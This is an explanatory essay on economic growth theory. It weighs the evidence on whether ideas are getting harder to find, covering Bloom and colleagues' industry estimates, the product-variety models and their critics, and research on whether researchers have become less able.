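Even without population growth, research effort can grow for a long time. Jones counts fewer than 10 million researchers among the world's more than 7 billion people, and China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined. He estimates that tripling the number of researchers worldwide would eventually raise incomes by 44 percent, and a sevenfold increase would raise them by 91 percent. If half of that gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth.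 Women made up less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016, and the economist Jean-Felix Brouillette estimates that removing the barriers that keep them out could add up to 0.3 points a year for a century. These are also level effects, but the extra growth could continue beyond the lifetime of anyone alive today. AI systems that do research could further loosen the limit that population places on research effort.

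### Should lasting growth depend on population?

Many economists disliked making population the only lasting source of growth, because Romer and those who followed him had wanted to explain growth through the decisions of firms, students and governments. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, acknowledged that his results were "sufficiently at odds with the spirit of the endogenous growth literature" that other researchers looked for alternatives.

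Countries with fast-growing populations do not usually get rich faster, and often they get rich more slowly, which is an obvious objection to the model. Jones replied that the model applies to all the countries that produce new ideas, taken together, so one country's own population hardly matters for its growth. A country whose population grows faster also has to put more investment into equipping new workers, which lowers income per person. The model includes this effect, so it is consistent with the pattern across countries.

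Improving researchers' skills might also sustain growth without adding more researchers. In a 1988 model by Robert Lucas, people's skills can grow exponentially forever. If researchers' skills did so, a constant number of researchers could sustain growth. But Lucas's result requires people to gain new skills in exact proportion to the skills they inherit. A child whose parents have twice as much education would have to learn twice as much from each hour of school, and Jones finds essentially no evidence for that. If twenty years of education make a researcher, say, twice as productive as someone with none, the same education will give the next generation of researchers the same advantage.

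Jones's main reply is that Romer's model needs β to be exactly zero, and there is no particular reason why it should be. A model can produce steady growth forever only if something in it grows in proportion to its own size. *How I Work and Other Random Points* (Jones 2023) identifies this as capital in the AK model, skills in Lucas's, ideas in Romer's and people in Jones's own. In the first three, the proportionality has to be exact. If β is slightly above zero, growth in Romer's model eventually fades unless research effort keeps rising, and if it is slightly below zero, growth speeds up without limit.

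Population growth depends on population size because people reproduce in proportion to their number, which *Population and Ideas* (Jones 1998) calls a fact of nature. Twice as many people with the same habits have twice as many children, just as twice as many bacteria produce twice as many new ones.

This is a good argument for putting the proportionality in the population equation. It explains why a population can grow exponentially, but not why people would keep having enough children to sustain that growth, and in rich countries they no longer do. The objection matters more for the distant future than for the record since 1950. Population growth accounts for only about 0.3 of the 2 percentage points of American growth in that period, and the model's explanation of why growth stayed flat depends mainly on β being well above zero.

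## Are ideas getting harder to find in particular industries?

National figures alone cannot establish that β is well above zero. They would look the same if research on chips or corn were as productive as ever and the extra researchers had spread out over more products. To tell the difference, economists have to look at research with a single aim, such as raising the yield of an acre of corn, where they can measure both the effort and the progress. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb did this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), and reported that ideas were getting harder to find everywhere they looked. Much of the detail is in a 2017 version of the paper with the same title.

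### From spending to researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate of whatever the research is supposed to improve, divided by research effort. If 1,000 researchers raise yields by 2 percent a year, and a generation later it takes 4,000 to do the same, research productivity has fallen by a factor of four. Romer's equation implies that this ratio stays constant, however many researchers there are.

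Companies usually publish how much they spend on research but not how many researchers they employ. Bloom and colleagues therefore divided spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. A laboratory that spends $100 million a year when that average is $50,000 counts as 2,000 researchers. If its budget quadruples while the average income doubles, it counts as 4,000. Adjusting only for inflation would exaggerate the increase in research. Pay rises faster than prices in a growing economy, so a laboratory with an unchanged staff would seem to do more research every year.

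Dividing research spending by pay also partly adjusts for talent. If laboratories have to hire less able people as they expand, and pay them less, the new recruits count for less, though only as far as pay reflects ability. The average graduate may also have become less able as more people go to college. If so, the pay of a good researcher has risen faster than graduates' average income, and the method overstates the growth in research. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they used GDP per person instead of graduates' income.

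They assumed no duplication of work, so they set λ to one. When they set λ to three quarters instead, estimated research productivity fell about three quarters as fast in most cases.

They first applied the method to the United States as a whole. They measured research by the national accounts' broad figure for investment in intellectual property, which rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth fell by a little less than half. Research productivity therefore dropped by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year, so the country had to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth constant. Most of the drop comes from the rise in research, since slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

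### Chips, crops, medicines and companies

The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That works out to 35 percent growth a year, which Bloom and colleagues treated as constant from 1971 to 2014. The research effort of about thirty chip companies and eleven equipment makers around the world rose 18-fold over those years, so the same doubling took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

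The measured rise in research depends on which research is counted. Semiconductors fell from three quarters of Intel's patents in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's research by the share of its patents that were for semiconductors, the rise fell to eightfold. Under a broader definition, it rose to 26-fold. Intel's research alone grew 347-fold, but this is a poor measure of the industry's growth because Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971. In the published paper, Bloom and colleagues also used the chip industry's TFP instead of transistor counts. Research productivity on that measure fell by a factor of between 5 and 13 from 1975 to 2011, according to lecture slides summarising the paper (Bui, 2025).

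For crops, progress means growth in yield per acre between 1969 and 2009. Bui defines research in two ways, first as work on better seeds alone and then more broadly, adding crop protection such as pesticides. Research on corn seed rose 23-fold while yield growth fell by more than half, so research productivity fell by a factor of 52. On the broader definition it fell by a factor of 12. The declines were smaller for wheat (factors of 12 and 4) and soybeans (19 and 6). For cotton, research productivity fell by a factor of about 4 on the seed definition but rose by about two thirds on the broader one, because research grew only 1.7-fold and yields began to grow faster.

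The medical evidence is more mixed. The number of new molecular entities, which are drugs with a newly approved active ingredient, fell relative to research effort by 3.5 percent a year between 1970 and 2015, to about a fifth of where it started. For cancer and heart disease, Bloom and colleagues estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates. They had no figures for research spending by disease, so they measured research effort by counting scientific papers. Research productivity fell by a factor of 5 for heart disease but only 1.2 for all cancers. Counting only papers on clinical trials raises those factors to 25 for heart disease and 5 for cancer. Allowing for some duplicated work turns the 1.2-fold decline for cancer into a small rise. Cancer research also became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field can apparently become easier to find before they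 become harder.

To see whether these cases were typical, Bloom and colleagues studied publicly listed American companies. Among the 469 they could follow across three decades from 1980, research effort rose 3.8-fold and sales growth per researcher fell by a factor of 9. Sales growth per researcher rose at about 12 percent of the companies. This is weaker evidence than the case studies, because sales can grow for many reasons besides research. Companies also tend to grow more slowly as they get larger, which would look like falling research productivity even if their ideas were as good as ever. The published paper added data from the census of manufacturing, where research productivity fell by 7.8 percent a year. Counting scientists directly, with no adjustment for pay, gave a decline of 6.0 percent a year, which suggests that the decline does not come from the method of converting spending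 into researchers.

### Why chips show milder diminishing returns

β is the rate at which research productivity falls, divided by the rate at which technology improves. These are the estimates from the 2017 version. Where a crop has two figures, the first counts seed research only and the second adds crop protection.

| What the research improves | Period | Change in research productivity, % a year | β |
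|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3 | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9; −6.2 | 7.2; 4.5 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3; −4.4 | 6.3; 3.8 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1; −3.3 | 6.8; 3.7 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4; +1.3 | 2.5; −0.9 |
| Listed companies' sales | Three decades | −11.1 | 1.1 |
| Listed companies' market value | Three decades | −9.2 | 0.9 |
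| Listed companies' employment | Three decades | −14.5 | 1.8 |
| Listed companies' sales per worker | Three decades | −4.5 | 1.1 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet β is far lower for chips because they improved so much more. Each doubling of the transistor count made further percentage gains only about 15 percent harder, but the count doubled more than twenty times between 1971 and 2014. For the whole economy, a doubling of TFP makes further growth more than ten times as hard, but TFP takes 46 years to double at 1.5 percent a year.

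Bloom and colleagues think research on chips grew so fast because chips have so many uses. Demand for better chips justified hiring ever more researchers, who advanced the technology quickly, which made the next step harder. In a field with a high β, research productivity could fall more slowly because few people work on it and they make little progress.

β also depends on the units, which makes comparisons between sectors less reliable than the table suggests. If engineers measured progress by the width of a transistor instead of the number that fit on a chip, the same history would show about 17 percent improvement a year instead of 35, and β would come out at about 0.4. Nobody knows how many doublings of the transistor count are worth one doubling of a computer's usefulness. Chips would have to be very much less useful than their transistor counts suggest before β reached 3, though, so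 some of the difference is probably real.

Bloom and colleagues' definition, applied to Jones's counts for 1950 to 1993, implies that research productivity also fell in other rich countries, roughly 12-fold in Germany and more than 15-fold in Japan. These estimates are less precise than the American ones because both countries were still catching up for much of that time. China grew largely by adopting existing technology, so dividing its growth by its number of researchers is a poor measure of how hard new ideas are to find.

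### Percentages or bushels

All of these estimates except the medical ones assume that each idea raises output by a fixed percentage. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) argues that the result depends on this assumption. The number of transistors added to a chip each year was more than a million times as large in 2014 as in 1971. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose 64,000-fold instead of falling 18-fold. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly argues that it is hardly surprising that the next doubling of chip density took many more researchers than the first, because chips had become about 32 million times as dense since 1970.

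Bloom and colleagues accept that ideas have no natural unit, and wrote in the paper that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They chose percentages because living standards in rich countries have grown by a roughly constant percentage for more than a century. That is the right choice for explaining why growth stayed flat. But it doesn't follow that scientists have fewer good ideas than they used to, and Guzey and colleagues are right that the paper's title, and some of its authors' writing for a general audience, suggest they do.

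Counting progress in fixed amounts seems most natural for crops, because yields have risen in a nearly straight line. Suppose an acre of corn produces 100 bushels and gains 2 more every year, so its yield is initially growing by 2 percent a year. Forty years later the acre produces 180 bushels and still gains 2 a year, but growth is down to 1.1 percent. If the number of plant breeders has not changed, Bloom and colleagues would say that research productivity has fallen by almost half. A breeder could fairly reply that the same amount of research still adds 2 bushels per acre every year. A review published by the OECD uses a similar example to explain why economists disagree about the evidence.

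But research on corn seed rose 23-fold, so even if the annual gain in bushels had never fallen, the gain per researcher would have dropped by a factor of 23, or by a factor of 5 under the broader definition of research. Counting in bushels removes only the part of the decline that comes from slower percentage growth. Similarly, measuring absolute gains for the whole economy would leave a drop of roughly 23-fold instead of 41-fold. Among the main cases, changing the unit reverses the result only for chips, because only chips had an enormous increase in absolute gains.

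Guzey and colleagues also object that the unit of progress changes from case to case. Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life because life expectancy rises in a straight line, but they measured crop yields in percentage growth even though yields also rise in a straight line. If economists always pick the unit in which progress looks steady, the number of researchers alone determines whether ideas seem to be getting harder to find. This is a fair criticism of the claim to have used one consistent method. It weakens the finding less, because if steady progress in any sensible unit took several times as many researchers, keeping up that progress did get harder.

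### Does TFP grow by constant amounts?

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, applied the straight-line idea to the whole economy and found that TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) test this more formally in *Is Growth Additive?*. If American TFP is set at 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since then, which was 2.5 percent growth at the start. After forty years TFP had doubled, so the same increase was only 1.25 percent, and after sixty years it was 1 percent.

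They fitted a constant-percentage and a constant-amount growth model to the years 1947 to 1983 and used each to predict 1984 to 2019. The constant-percentage forecast was much too high, while the constant-amount forecast stayed close to what happened. They then compared ten-year forecasts using data from 1890 to 2022. They could not tell which model was better from the data before about 1960, but by 2022 the estimated probability of the constant-amount model was close to one. Across 23 countries, ten-year forecasts based on constant percentages had errors 30 to 60 percent larger than those based on constant amounts.

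That probability compares only two models. Callum Jones and colleagues acknowledge that TFP might curve upwards more gently than constant percentage growth implies, and that their test would not rule this out. Philippon also finds that the annual gain changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can look a lot like exponential growth over a long period, so his result is most useful as a description of the past ninety years. It implies that American growth slowed after 1973 because a constant gain was being divided by an ever larger total, not because the trend broke. If the pattern continued without another jump, percentage growth would gradually fall towards zero, although living standards would still rise by larger amounts each year as capital accumulated.

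This matters for β, which Callum Jones and colleagues infer is close to one, meaning that a researcher adds the same absolute amount to technology however much is already known. This inference holds only if research effort has been roughly constant. If effort rose 23-fold while the yearly gain stayed the same, each researcher now adds far less, even in absolute terms, and β must be well above one. Callum Jones and colleagues can reply that formal research and development is only part of the work behind innovation, and that estimates of β based on it are unstable. So the choice between a β of one and a β of three depends largely on how far one trusts the counts of researchers. In their response to Guzey, published with his essay, Bloom and colleagues took straight-line growth as support for their case, because if it takes exponentially more research just to keep TFP rising in a straight line,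 exponential growth is certainly getting harder.

### How far can the measurements be trusted?

Guzey and colleagues criticize TFP more broadly as a measure of technological progress. American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, yet the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16 percent, and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, and Japan's was lower in 2009 than in 1990. These declines can't plausibly mean that technology went backwards. More recently, Lashkari and Pearce (2026) report in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown* that TFP growth in American manufacturing fell to near zero between 2010 and 2022, which, taken literally, would mean that the industry's researchers achieved almost nothing for twelve years.

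TFP is clearly a poor measure of invention over a decade, or in a country with other economic troubles. But as with the G-5 figures, errors could overturn the long-run result only if they hid a huge acceleration in growth. Research effort in Bloom and colleagues' data typically doubles every 10 to 15 years, so the true growth rate would have had to double just as often to keep pace.

For chips, Guzey and colleagues show how the 18-fold rise in researchers could disappear. Counting only semiconductor research reduces it to eightfold, as Bloom and colleagues had already found. If half of that research now goes into solar cells, sensors and other devices, the rise is fourfold. If the most gifted engineers have moved to software companies and the typical chip researcher has a quarter as many ideas as before, the effective number of researchers has not risen. And if large old companies also now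 take twice as long to turn ideas into products, ideas have become easier to find.

They describe this as a hypothetical exercise and think it extremely unlikely that the research needed for each doubling really stayed constant. Only the first of the four steps rests on data about chip companies. The talent adjustment also has to be very large, and it assumes that pay does not already reflect the loss. But counting researchers cannot settle the point raised by the last step. If companies have become worse at using good ideas, research productivity falls even though the ideas are still there. The measurements show that progress takes more research than it used to, but not how much of that is due to the ideas and how much to the organisations looking for them.

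Yields and transistor counts reflect adoption as well as invention. A breeder may finish a new variety years before most farmers plant it, and yields also depend on weather, fertiliser and land quality. Bloom and colleagues chose yield per acre over output per farmer because machinery affects it less. In response to the suggestion that farmers had moved onto worse soil, they pointed out that the acreage of some crops had shrunk. Adoption could still exaggerate the decline in research productivity if farmers in 1969 were catching up with a backlog of older inventions. But for corn seed, the backlog would have had to account for about 98 percent of yield growth in 1969 and none in 2009 to cancel the 52-fold drop. Adoption is less of a concern for transistor counts, which track the most advanced chips on sale rather than the ones most people own.

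The most direct challenge comes from Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), who conclude in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that ideas are not getting harder to find. Using census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they found that the return on an extra dollar of research had risen sharply, as had the percentage gain in TFP from 1 percent more research. The higher return per dollar is compatible with falling research productivity, because a 1 percent improvement is worth more to a company with larger sales, even if it takes more researchers to achieve. The larger percentage gain is harder to explain if research is becoming more difficult. It may partly reflect companies taking business from their rivals, which raises their own measured productivity more than the industry's.

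## Is the extra research spread over more products?

Jones later explained that Bloom and colleagues studied single industries largely to respond to a rival theory, the product-variety model. In this model, improving any one product is no harder than it used to be, but a larger economy has more products. The extra researchers are spread across them, so each product has about as many researchers as before.

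In *Growth Without Scale Effects*, Young took the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who wrote about invention in 1935. Gilfillan had noticed that inventors often solve the same problem in many different ways. One book showed 20 mechanisms for guiding the piston rod of a steam engine, and another described 18 methods of contraception. Young argued that a larger market leads to more of these alternatives. Consumers gain from the choice, but someone has to keep improving each product. Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt and others built similar models in the late 1990s. Economists also call these Schumpeterian or second-wave endogenous growth models.

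### How new products absorb new researchers

Suppose an economy has 10 products and 100 researchers, and each product's 10 researchers improve it by 2 percent a year. Then the population and the number of researchers both double. If there were still 10 products, each would have 20 researchers and improve by 4 percent a year, as Romer's equation implies. But each would also have twice the sales, and the higher profits would attract new firms. A new firm earns more from its own product than from sharing a rival's market, so firms keep adding products until there are 20. Each product then has the same sales and number of researchers as each had before the doubling, so it still improves by 2 percent a year.

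The simplest of these models put effort per product into Romer's equation in place of total effort:

growth rate of A = θ × S ÷ N

where N is the number of products and A now stands for their average quality. Growth is constant as long as S and N rise at the same rate.

Extra variety also makes people richer, but each increase in variety raises income only once. The gain depends on how readily buyers swap one product for another. With an elasticity of substitution of 4, doubling the number of products raises income by 26 percent. If the population and the number of products both grow by 1 percent a year, variety adds about a third of a percentage point to annual growth.

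So far this looks much like Jones's semi-endogenous model, where more people also mean higher income. The two differ most if the population stops growing. In a product-variety model, quality keeps improving by 2 percent a year, while in Jones's model growth fades towards zero. In Howitt's version, a country that permanently moves a larger share of its workers into research grows permanently faster. Policy has less effect on growth in Young's model, where a subsidy that covers a fixed share of every firm's research costs only brings in more products. A subsidy that rewards bigger improvements does raise growth.

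The theory cannot fully explain flat growth if the number of products rose only as fast as the number of workers. Research effort per product would then have more than quadrupled between 1950 and 1993, as research intensity did, and growth should have risen from 2 percent to over 8. For the theory to explain flat growth completely, the number of products must have risen about eightfold, as fast as the number of researchers, and nobody has a count of products that could confirm this.

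### Tests of the two theories

*Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* (Ha and Howitt, 2006) avoids this difficulty by measuring effort in money. It assumes that better technology makes each further improvement more expensive, and that the number of products depends on the economy's purchasing power as well as its population. Effort per product then corresponds to the share of GDP spent on research. In the United States this share stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent from 1957 to 2000, and TFP growth had no overall trend. Over roughly the same period, the growth rate of the G-5 research force fell by more than two thirds. In the semi-endogenous model, that fall should eventually have slowed TFP growth.

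They also tested the long-run relationships that each theory implies. If Jones's semi-endogenous theory is right, the number of researchers and the level of productivity should never drift far apart, after allowing for their different growth rates. Ha and Howitt found no such link, but research spending and GDP did stay together, as the product-variety theory implies. Finally, they fitted each theory to data ending in 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and forecast productivity up to 2000. The semi-endogenous theory did worse in eleven of twelve comparisons, and its average error was almost twice as large, because it kept predicting a slowdown while growth was picking up.

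This evidence is weaker than it looks. The forecasts stop at the height of the dot-com boom, and TFP growth roughly halved after 2007, so the predicted slowdown may just have come late. The share of GDP that the United States spends on research has also risen above its old range, to about 3.4 percent in 2024. And the result depends on measuring research effort by spending rather than by the number of researchers. Ha and Howitt's trend line for G-5 researchers per American worker roughly triples between 1950 and 2000.

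The trend evidence for the product-variety theory also depends on counting defence and space research. Without it, the share of GDP spent on research rises steadily, which the theory cannot easily explain, and the growth rate of the American research force no longer falls significantly. Ha and Howitt acknowledge that the trends would then favour the semi-endogenous model, although their other two tests would not. They prefer to include defence research because it made up more than half the total in some years and gave rise to much of the computer industry. They don't describe any of their tests as decisive, and when they fitted the two theories to the whole period, neither did much better than a straight line.

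Many economists have since repeated the comparison with other data. *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models* (Herzer, 2020) reviews 17 studies, including work by Madsen, Ang, Venturini, and Fedderke and Liu, and runs its own test. *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models* (Kruse-Andersen, 2023) uses a general model that includes both theories as special cases.

| Test | Data | Measure of ideas | Theory favoured |
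|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Howitt | United States, 1950–2000 | TFP | Product-variety |
| Madsen (2008) | 21 OECD countries, 1965–2004, and 14 of them from 1900 | TFP | Product-variety |
| Ang and Madsen (2015) | 26 countries, 1870–2010 | Patents | Product-variety |
| Venturini (2012) | 20 American manufacturing industries, 1975–2003 | Patents | A mixture of the two |
| Fedderke and Liu (2017) | 13 countries, 1996–2010, and several sets of industries | TFP | Mostly neither |
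| Herzer | United States and 19 other OECD countries, 1980–2014 | TFP | Semi-endogenous |
| Kruse-Andersen | United States, 1953–2018 | TFP | Semi-endogenous or a mixture, not pure product-variety |

In the mixed version, the number of products grows more slowly than the population and ideas also get harder to find.

Herzer found much support for product-variety models in the literature but criticized the methods. Patents are a poor measure of ideas, since the growth in American patents between 1980 and 2014 would imply that output per worker rose 4.3 percent a year, when it rose 1.6 percent. Several studies filled long gaps in the researcher counts with estimates. For India, counts existed only every ten years before 1990. The resulting errors can hide a real link between researchers and productivity. Some studies concluded that research intensity had no lasting trend, although it plainly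 rises in their own charts.

He also points out that a positive link between research intensity and growth does not rule out the semi-endogenous model, because in that model growth also speeds up for a while when research intensity rises. His own test used researcher counts without filled-in years and found strong evidence for the semi-endogenous model, though 35 years is a short period for judging theories about the long run.

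Kruse-Andersen also found signs that earlier discoveries make later ones harder. In a previous version of *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, with data up to 2014, he forecast that growth in American GDP per worker would eventually settle between zero and 1.1 percent a year. The more recent tests therefore tend to support Jones, partly because American growth has slowed since Ha and Howitt wrote. But results that change this much with the measure and the period are weak evidence on their own.

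### Why case studies don't settle it

The industry studies look like better evidence against the theory. In the simplest product-variety models, a constant number of researchers improves a product at a constant rate, and Bloom and colleagues did not find this in chips or corn. But the theory could still hold if firms abandon a product once it becomes too hard to improve and move on to a new one.

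*Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) builds a model around this idea, using cameras as its example. Manufacturers developed the simple box camera into the single-lens reflex and gradually ran out of ways to improve film. Digital cameras then let them improve sensors, image processing and software. Ideas got harder to find for each kind of camera, but photography kept improving.

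In the model, a new firm enters with a product somewhat worse than the average one on the market and improves it until, at some unpredictable moment, the firm runs out of ideas. Its product then falls behind the others until the firm closes and newcomers take its place. When Aghion and colleagues chose parameters to match American business data, new products started at 87 percent of average quality and firms ran out of ideas after an average of about four years. Of the 2 percent annual growth in income per person, 1.67 percentage points came from better quality and 0.33 from more variety. If population growth fell from 1 percent to zero, income growth would fall only to 1.78 percent. These figures only illustrate the theory, because the parameters were chosen to produce 2 percent growth.

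The argument depends on Aghion and colleagues' assumption that a new product's initial quality rises in step with the average quality of products already on sale. If new products always started at the same quality, each firm's improvements would be lost when it closed, average quality would stop rising, and the model would become semi-endogenous. To support the assumption, they cite evidence that newer American factories are more productive than older ones were when they opened. But almost any theory in which technology advances would predict this, so the evidence hardly helps to choose between such theories.

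Corn and chips pose another problem for this account. Firms in the model stop working on a product when they can't improve it further, yet research on corn seed and chips grew many times over as progress became harder. Corn yields also include the gains from every new type of seed that farmers adopted. A defender could reply that "corn seed" covers a growing number of separate products, such as varieties for different soils and climates, each with its own breeders. To settle the matter, economists would have to track research effort, progress and the number of products across successive technologies that serve the same need.

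### The trouble with too much variety

Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, raises a more basic objection in *Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety*. In his summary of the paper, *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* (Trammell, 2025), he argues that nearly all product-variety models have an absurd implication. If spreading researchers over more products keeps growth from speeding up, concentrating them on fewer products should speed it up enormously.

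Suppose that in the simple model, with growth of 2 percent a year and an elasticity of substitution of 4, a government halves the number of products and moves the researchers to those that remain. The loss of variety cuts income by 21 percent, but each product has twice as many researchers, so growth doubles to 4 percent. After about 12 years, income catches up with what it would have been without the change, and from then on it is higher.

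The government can then repeat the halving, which lowers income by another 21 percent and doubles growth to 8 percent. If it waits each time until income is twice what it was before the last halving, the first round takes about 23 years, the next less than 12 and the one after that less than 6. Because each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into about 46 years, and by then income has passed every finite level.

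If a government cut the range of products further, to a thousandth of its original size, income would fall by 90 percent, but growth would rise to 2,000 percent a year and make up the loss in about six weeks. Trammell concludes that in most product-variety models, an economy could produce unlimited output in an arbitrarily short time by shrinking its range of products fast enough.

Taken literally, this requires two false assumptions, that the range of products can shrink indefinitely and that researchers can switch between products at once. People need more than one product, and a specialist in batteries can't become a specialist in vaccines overnight. But even a modest version of the policy would bring huge gains. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects*, a 2026 working paper, estimates that permanently cutting variety to early modern levels would be worth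 as much as a roughly hundredfold rise in income. Any country could have tried something similar by subsidising research on existing products, and a large firm or a charity could have done so on a smaller scale. It is hard to believe that all of them overlooked such an opportunity.

Young's original model avoids this result because it assumes severe diminishing returns to research on each product. The research needed rises exponentially with the size of the improvement, so each doubling of the researchers on a product adds only a fixed amount to the factor by which its quality improves. Suppose a normal team makes the next generation of a product 1.5 times as good as the last, and a team twice the size makes it 1.8 times as good. A team about a thousand times the size, after ten doublings, would make it only 4.5 times as good. In the simple model, the same concentration of researchers would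 raise growth a thousandfold. In Young's model, the market still provides too many products and improves them too slowly, but there is a best number of products and growth stays finite.

Some limit of this kind is plausible. Trammell remarks that perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. After Trammell and Jones pointed out the problem, Aghion and colleagues added a ceiling on how fast any product can improve, set high enough that it never affects the market outcome. But severe diminishing returns weaken the original explanation. If extra researchers on a product achieve so little, a larger research force could not have raised growth by much even if the number of products had never changed. The 2026 paper also calls the assumption empirically questionable, and concludes that the growing number of products is not the main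 reason growth failed to speed up.

The alternative is that economies have wasted most of their research on trivial product variety for generations, which Trammell finds much less plausible. He guesses that ideas getting harder to find explains most, but not all, of the long fall in research productivity. He is reluctant to dismiss the product-variety theory because so many growth economists still hold it.

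### Do these models need exact values?

Jones also objects to what he calls the "double knife-edge". Steady growth in a product-variety model requires β to be exactly zero, as in Romer's model, and the number of products to grow exactly as fast as the population. If the number of products grows more slowly, effort per product keeps rising and so does the growth rate, while if it grows faster, the growth rate dwindles. Young used the same term for his own result. He noted that if a wider choice makes buyers less responsive to quality, a larger economy will grow more slowly.

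Small departures from the exact values this explanation requires hardly matter for growth since 1950. If the population grew 1 percent a year and the number of products 0.9 percent, with a constant share of people in research, growth would take about 700 years to double. With β at 0.1 and constant effort per product, growth of 2 percent would take 500 years to halve. The objection is serious for claims about growth lasting forever. The problem for explaining postwar growth is that the true values may be far from the required ones, as Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β suggest.

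Ha and Howitt replied that exact values make a theory better because it can then fit fewer possible results. When they estimated the values from the data, the estimates did not fit the semi-endogenous model, even when it allowed research to be spread over products to some extent, though many of the estimates were imprecise.

Peretto responded in 2018 with a model that doesn't need exact values, and in 2025 with another version, written with Filippo Massari. Trammell thinks both versions succeed. But for most parameter values in the 2018 model, growth would accelerate without limit if the range of products and the total research effort were held fixed. An economy could speed up growth this way without cutting any existing products, which makes the excess variety even harder to explain.

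## Have researchers become less productive for other reasons?

Progress per researcher can fall even if good ideas are as plentiful as ever. Today's researchers may be less able on average than those of 1950, or need longer training. They may also spend more time repeating each other's work, filling in forms or defending their employers' patents. Separating these causes from β matters because some would stop getting worse on their own, and governments or companies could reverse others.

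### Are researchers less able than they used to be?

If the ablest people go into research first, a growing research force has to take in less able ones. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, as the research force grew about sixfold. In a 2026 update, they estimate a fall of 52.6 percent between 1960 and 2021. The average fell because the newcomers were less able, which does not mean that any individual got worse.

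Nobody records research ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. In their model, people have a general ability useful in any graduate job, plus separate abilities for research and for other graduate work. People first decide whether a degree is worth the cost, then choose the kind of job that suits them better. As degrees become more worthwhile, people with less general ability get them too, and some of those people become researchers.

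If less able graduates join the most able, pay among graduates should become more spread out. This happened among both researchers and other graduates, and Ekerdt and Wu chose the spread of ability that best reproduces the change. They also found that, among people who switched jobs between 2010 and 2015, researchers who left research had earned about 5 percent less than those who stayed, while graduates who moved into research had earned 13 percent more than those who stayed in other work. This suggests that people on the borderline between research and other work are weaker than the average researcher but stronger than the average graduate outside research.

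Nearly all of the estimated decline comes from the expansion of college education. Graduates made up 10 percent of the American labour force in 1960 and 37 percent in 2017. The share of graduates who did research fell from 5.6 to 3.7 percent. This made research slightly more selective among graduates and offset a little of the decline.

If researchers have become less able on average, true research effort has grown more slowly than the number of researchers, and β must be lower. The 2024 version calculates this for TFP growth of 1.5 percent a year, no duplication, and long-run population growth of 1 percent a year.

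| | Counting researchers | Adjusting for ability |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of research effort, % a year | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| β | 1.72 | 0.93 |
| Long-run growth of income per person, % a year | 0.58 | 1.08 |

The adjustment multiplies predicted long-run growth by 1.85. That may be too much, because a sixfold rise in researchers over 57 years is about 3.2 percent a year, not 2.6. At the higher rate, β would fall from about 2.1 to 1.3, and the multiplier to 1.6. Lower ability would then explain a little over a third of the fall in research productivity since 1960, instead of almost half. The 2026 estimate covers four more years, so ability falls at nearly the same yearly rate and β would hardly change.

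The estimate's biggest weakness is its assumption that pay became more spread out only because ability did. Pay also became more unequal among workers without degrees, though by less, so other forces probably contributed. Ekerdt and Wu's calculations imply that if a tenth of the increase in pay spread had another cause, the fall in ability would be roughly 45 percent instead of 52.6 percent.

Ekerdt and Wu also assume that immigrants and US-born Americans are equally able on average. Dropping this assumption reduces the estimated fall since 1970 from 37.6 to 31.7 percent. But it implies that the average immigrant has more research ability than 95 percent of US-born Americans, which they consider extremely implausible.

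Some evidence from test scores, which don't depend on pay, supports the same conclusion. Two long-running American surveys, begun in 1979 and 1997, gave young people the armed forces' aptitude test. Participants who became scientists or engineers had lower and more varied scores in the 1997 survey than in the 1979 one, while other workers' scores did not shift. When Denmark expanded its PhD programmes after 2002, the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially. The evidence for the direction of the effect is therefore fairly convincing, but its size is less certain.

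Patents also seem to support the theory. American inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s got about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. But Ekerdt and Wu point out that this could also happen if each new generation of inventors had more to learn than the last.

### More to learn before the first discovery

Isaac Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, adds that researchers must first climb the giants' backs, and that this climb gets longer as knowledge accumulates. Benjamin Jones is a different economist from Charles Jones, who developed the semi-endogenous model.

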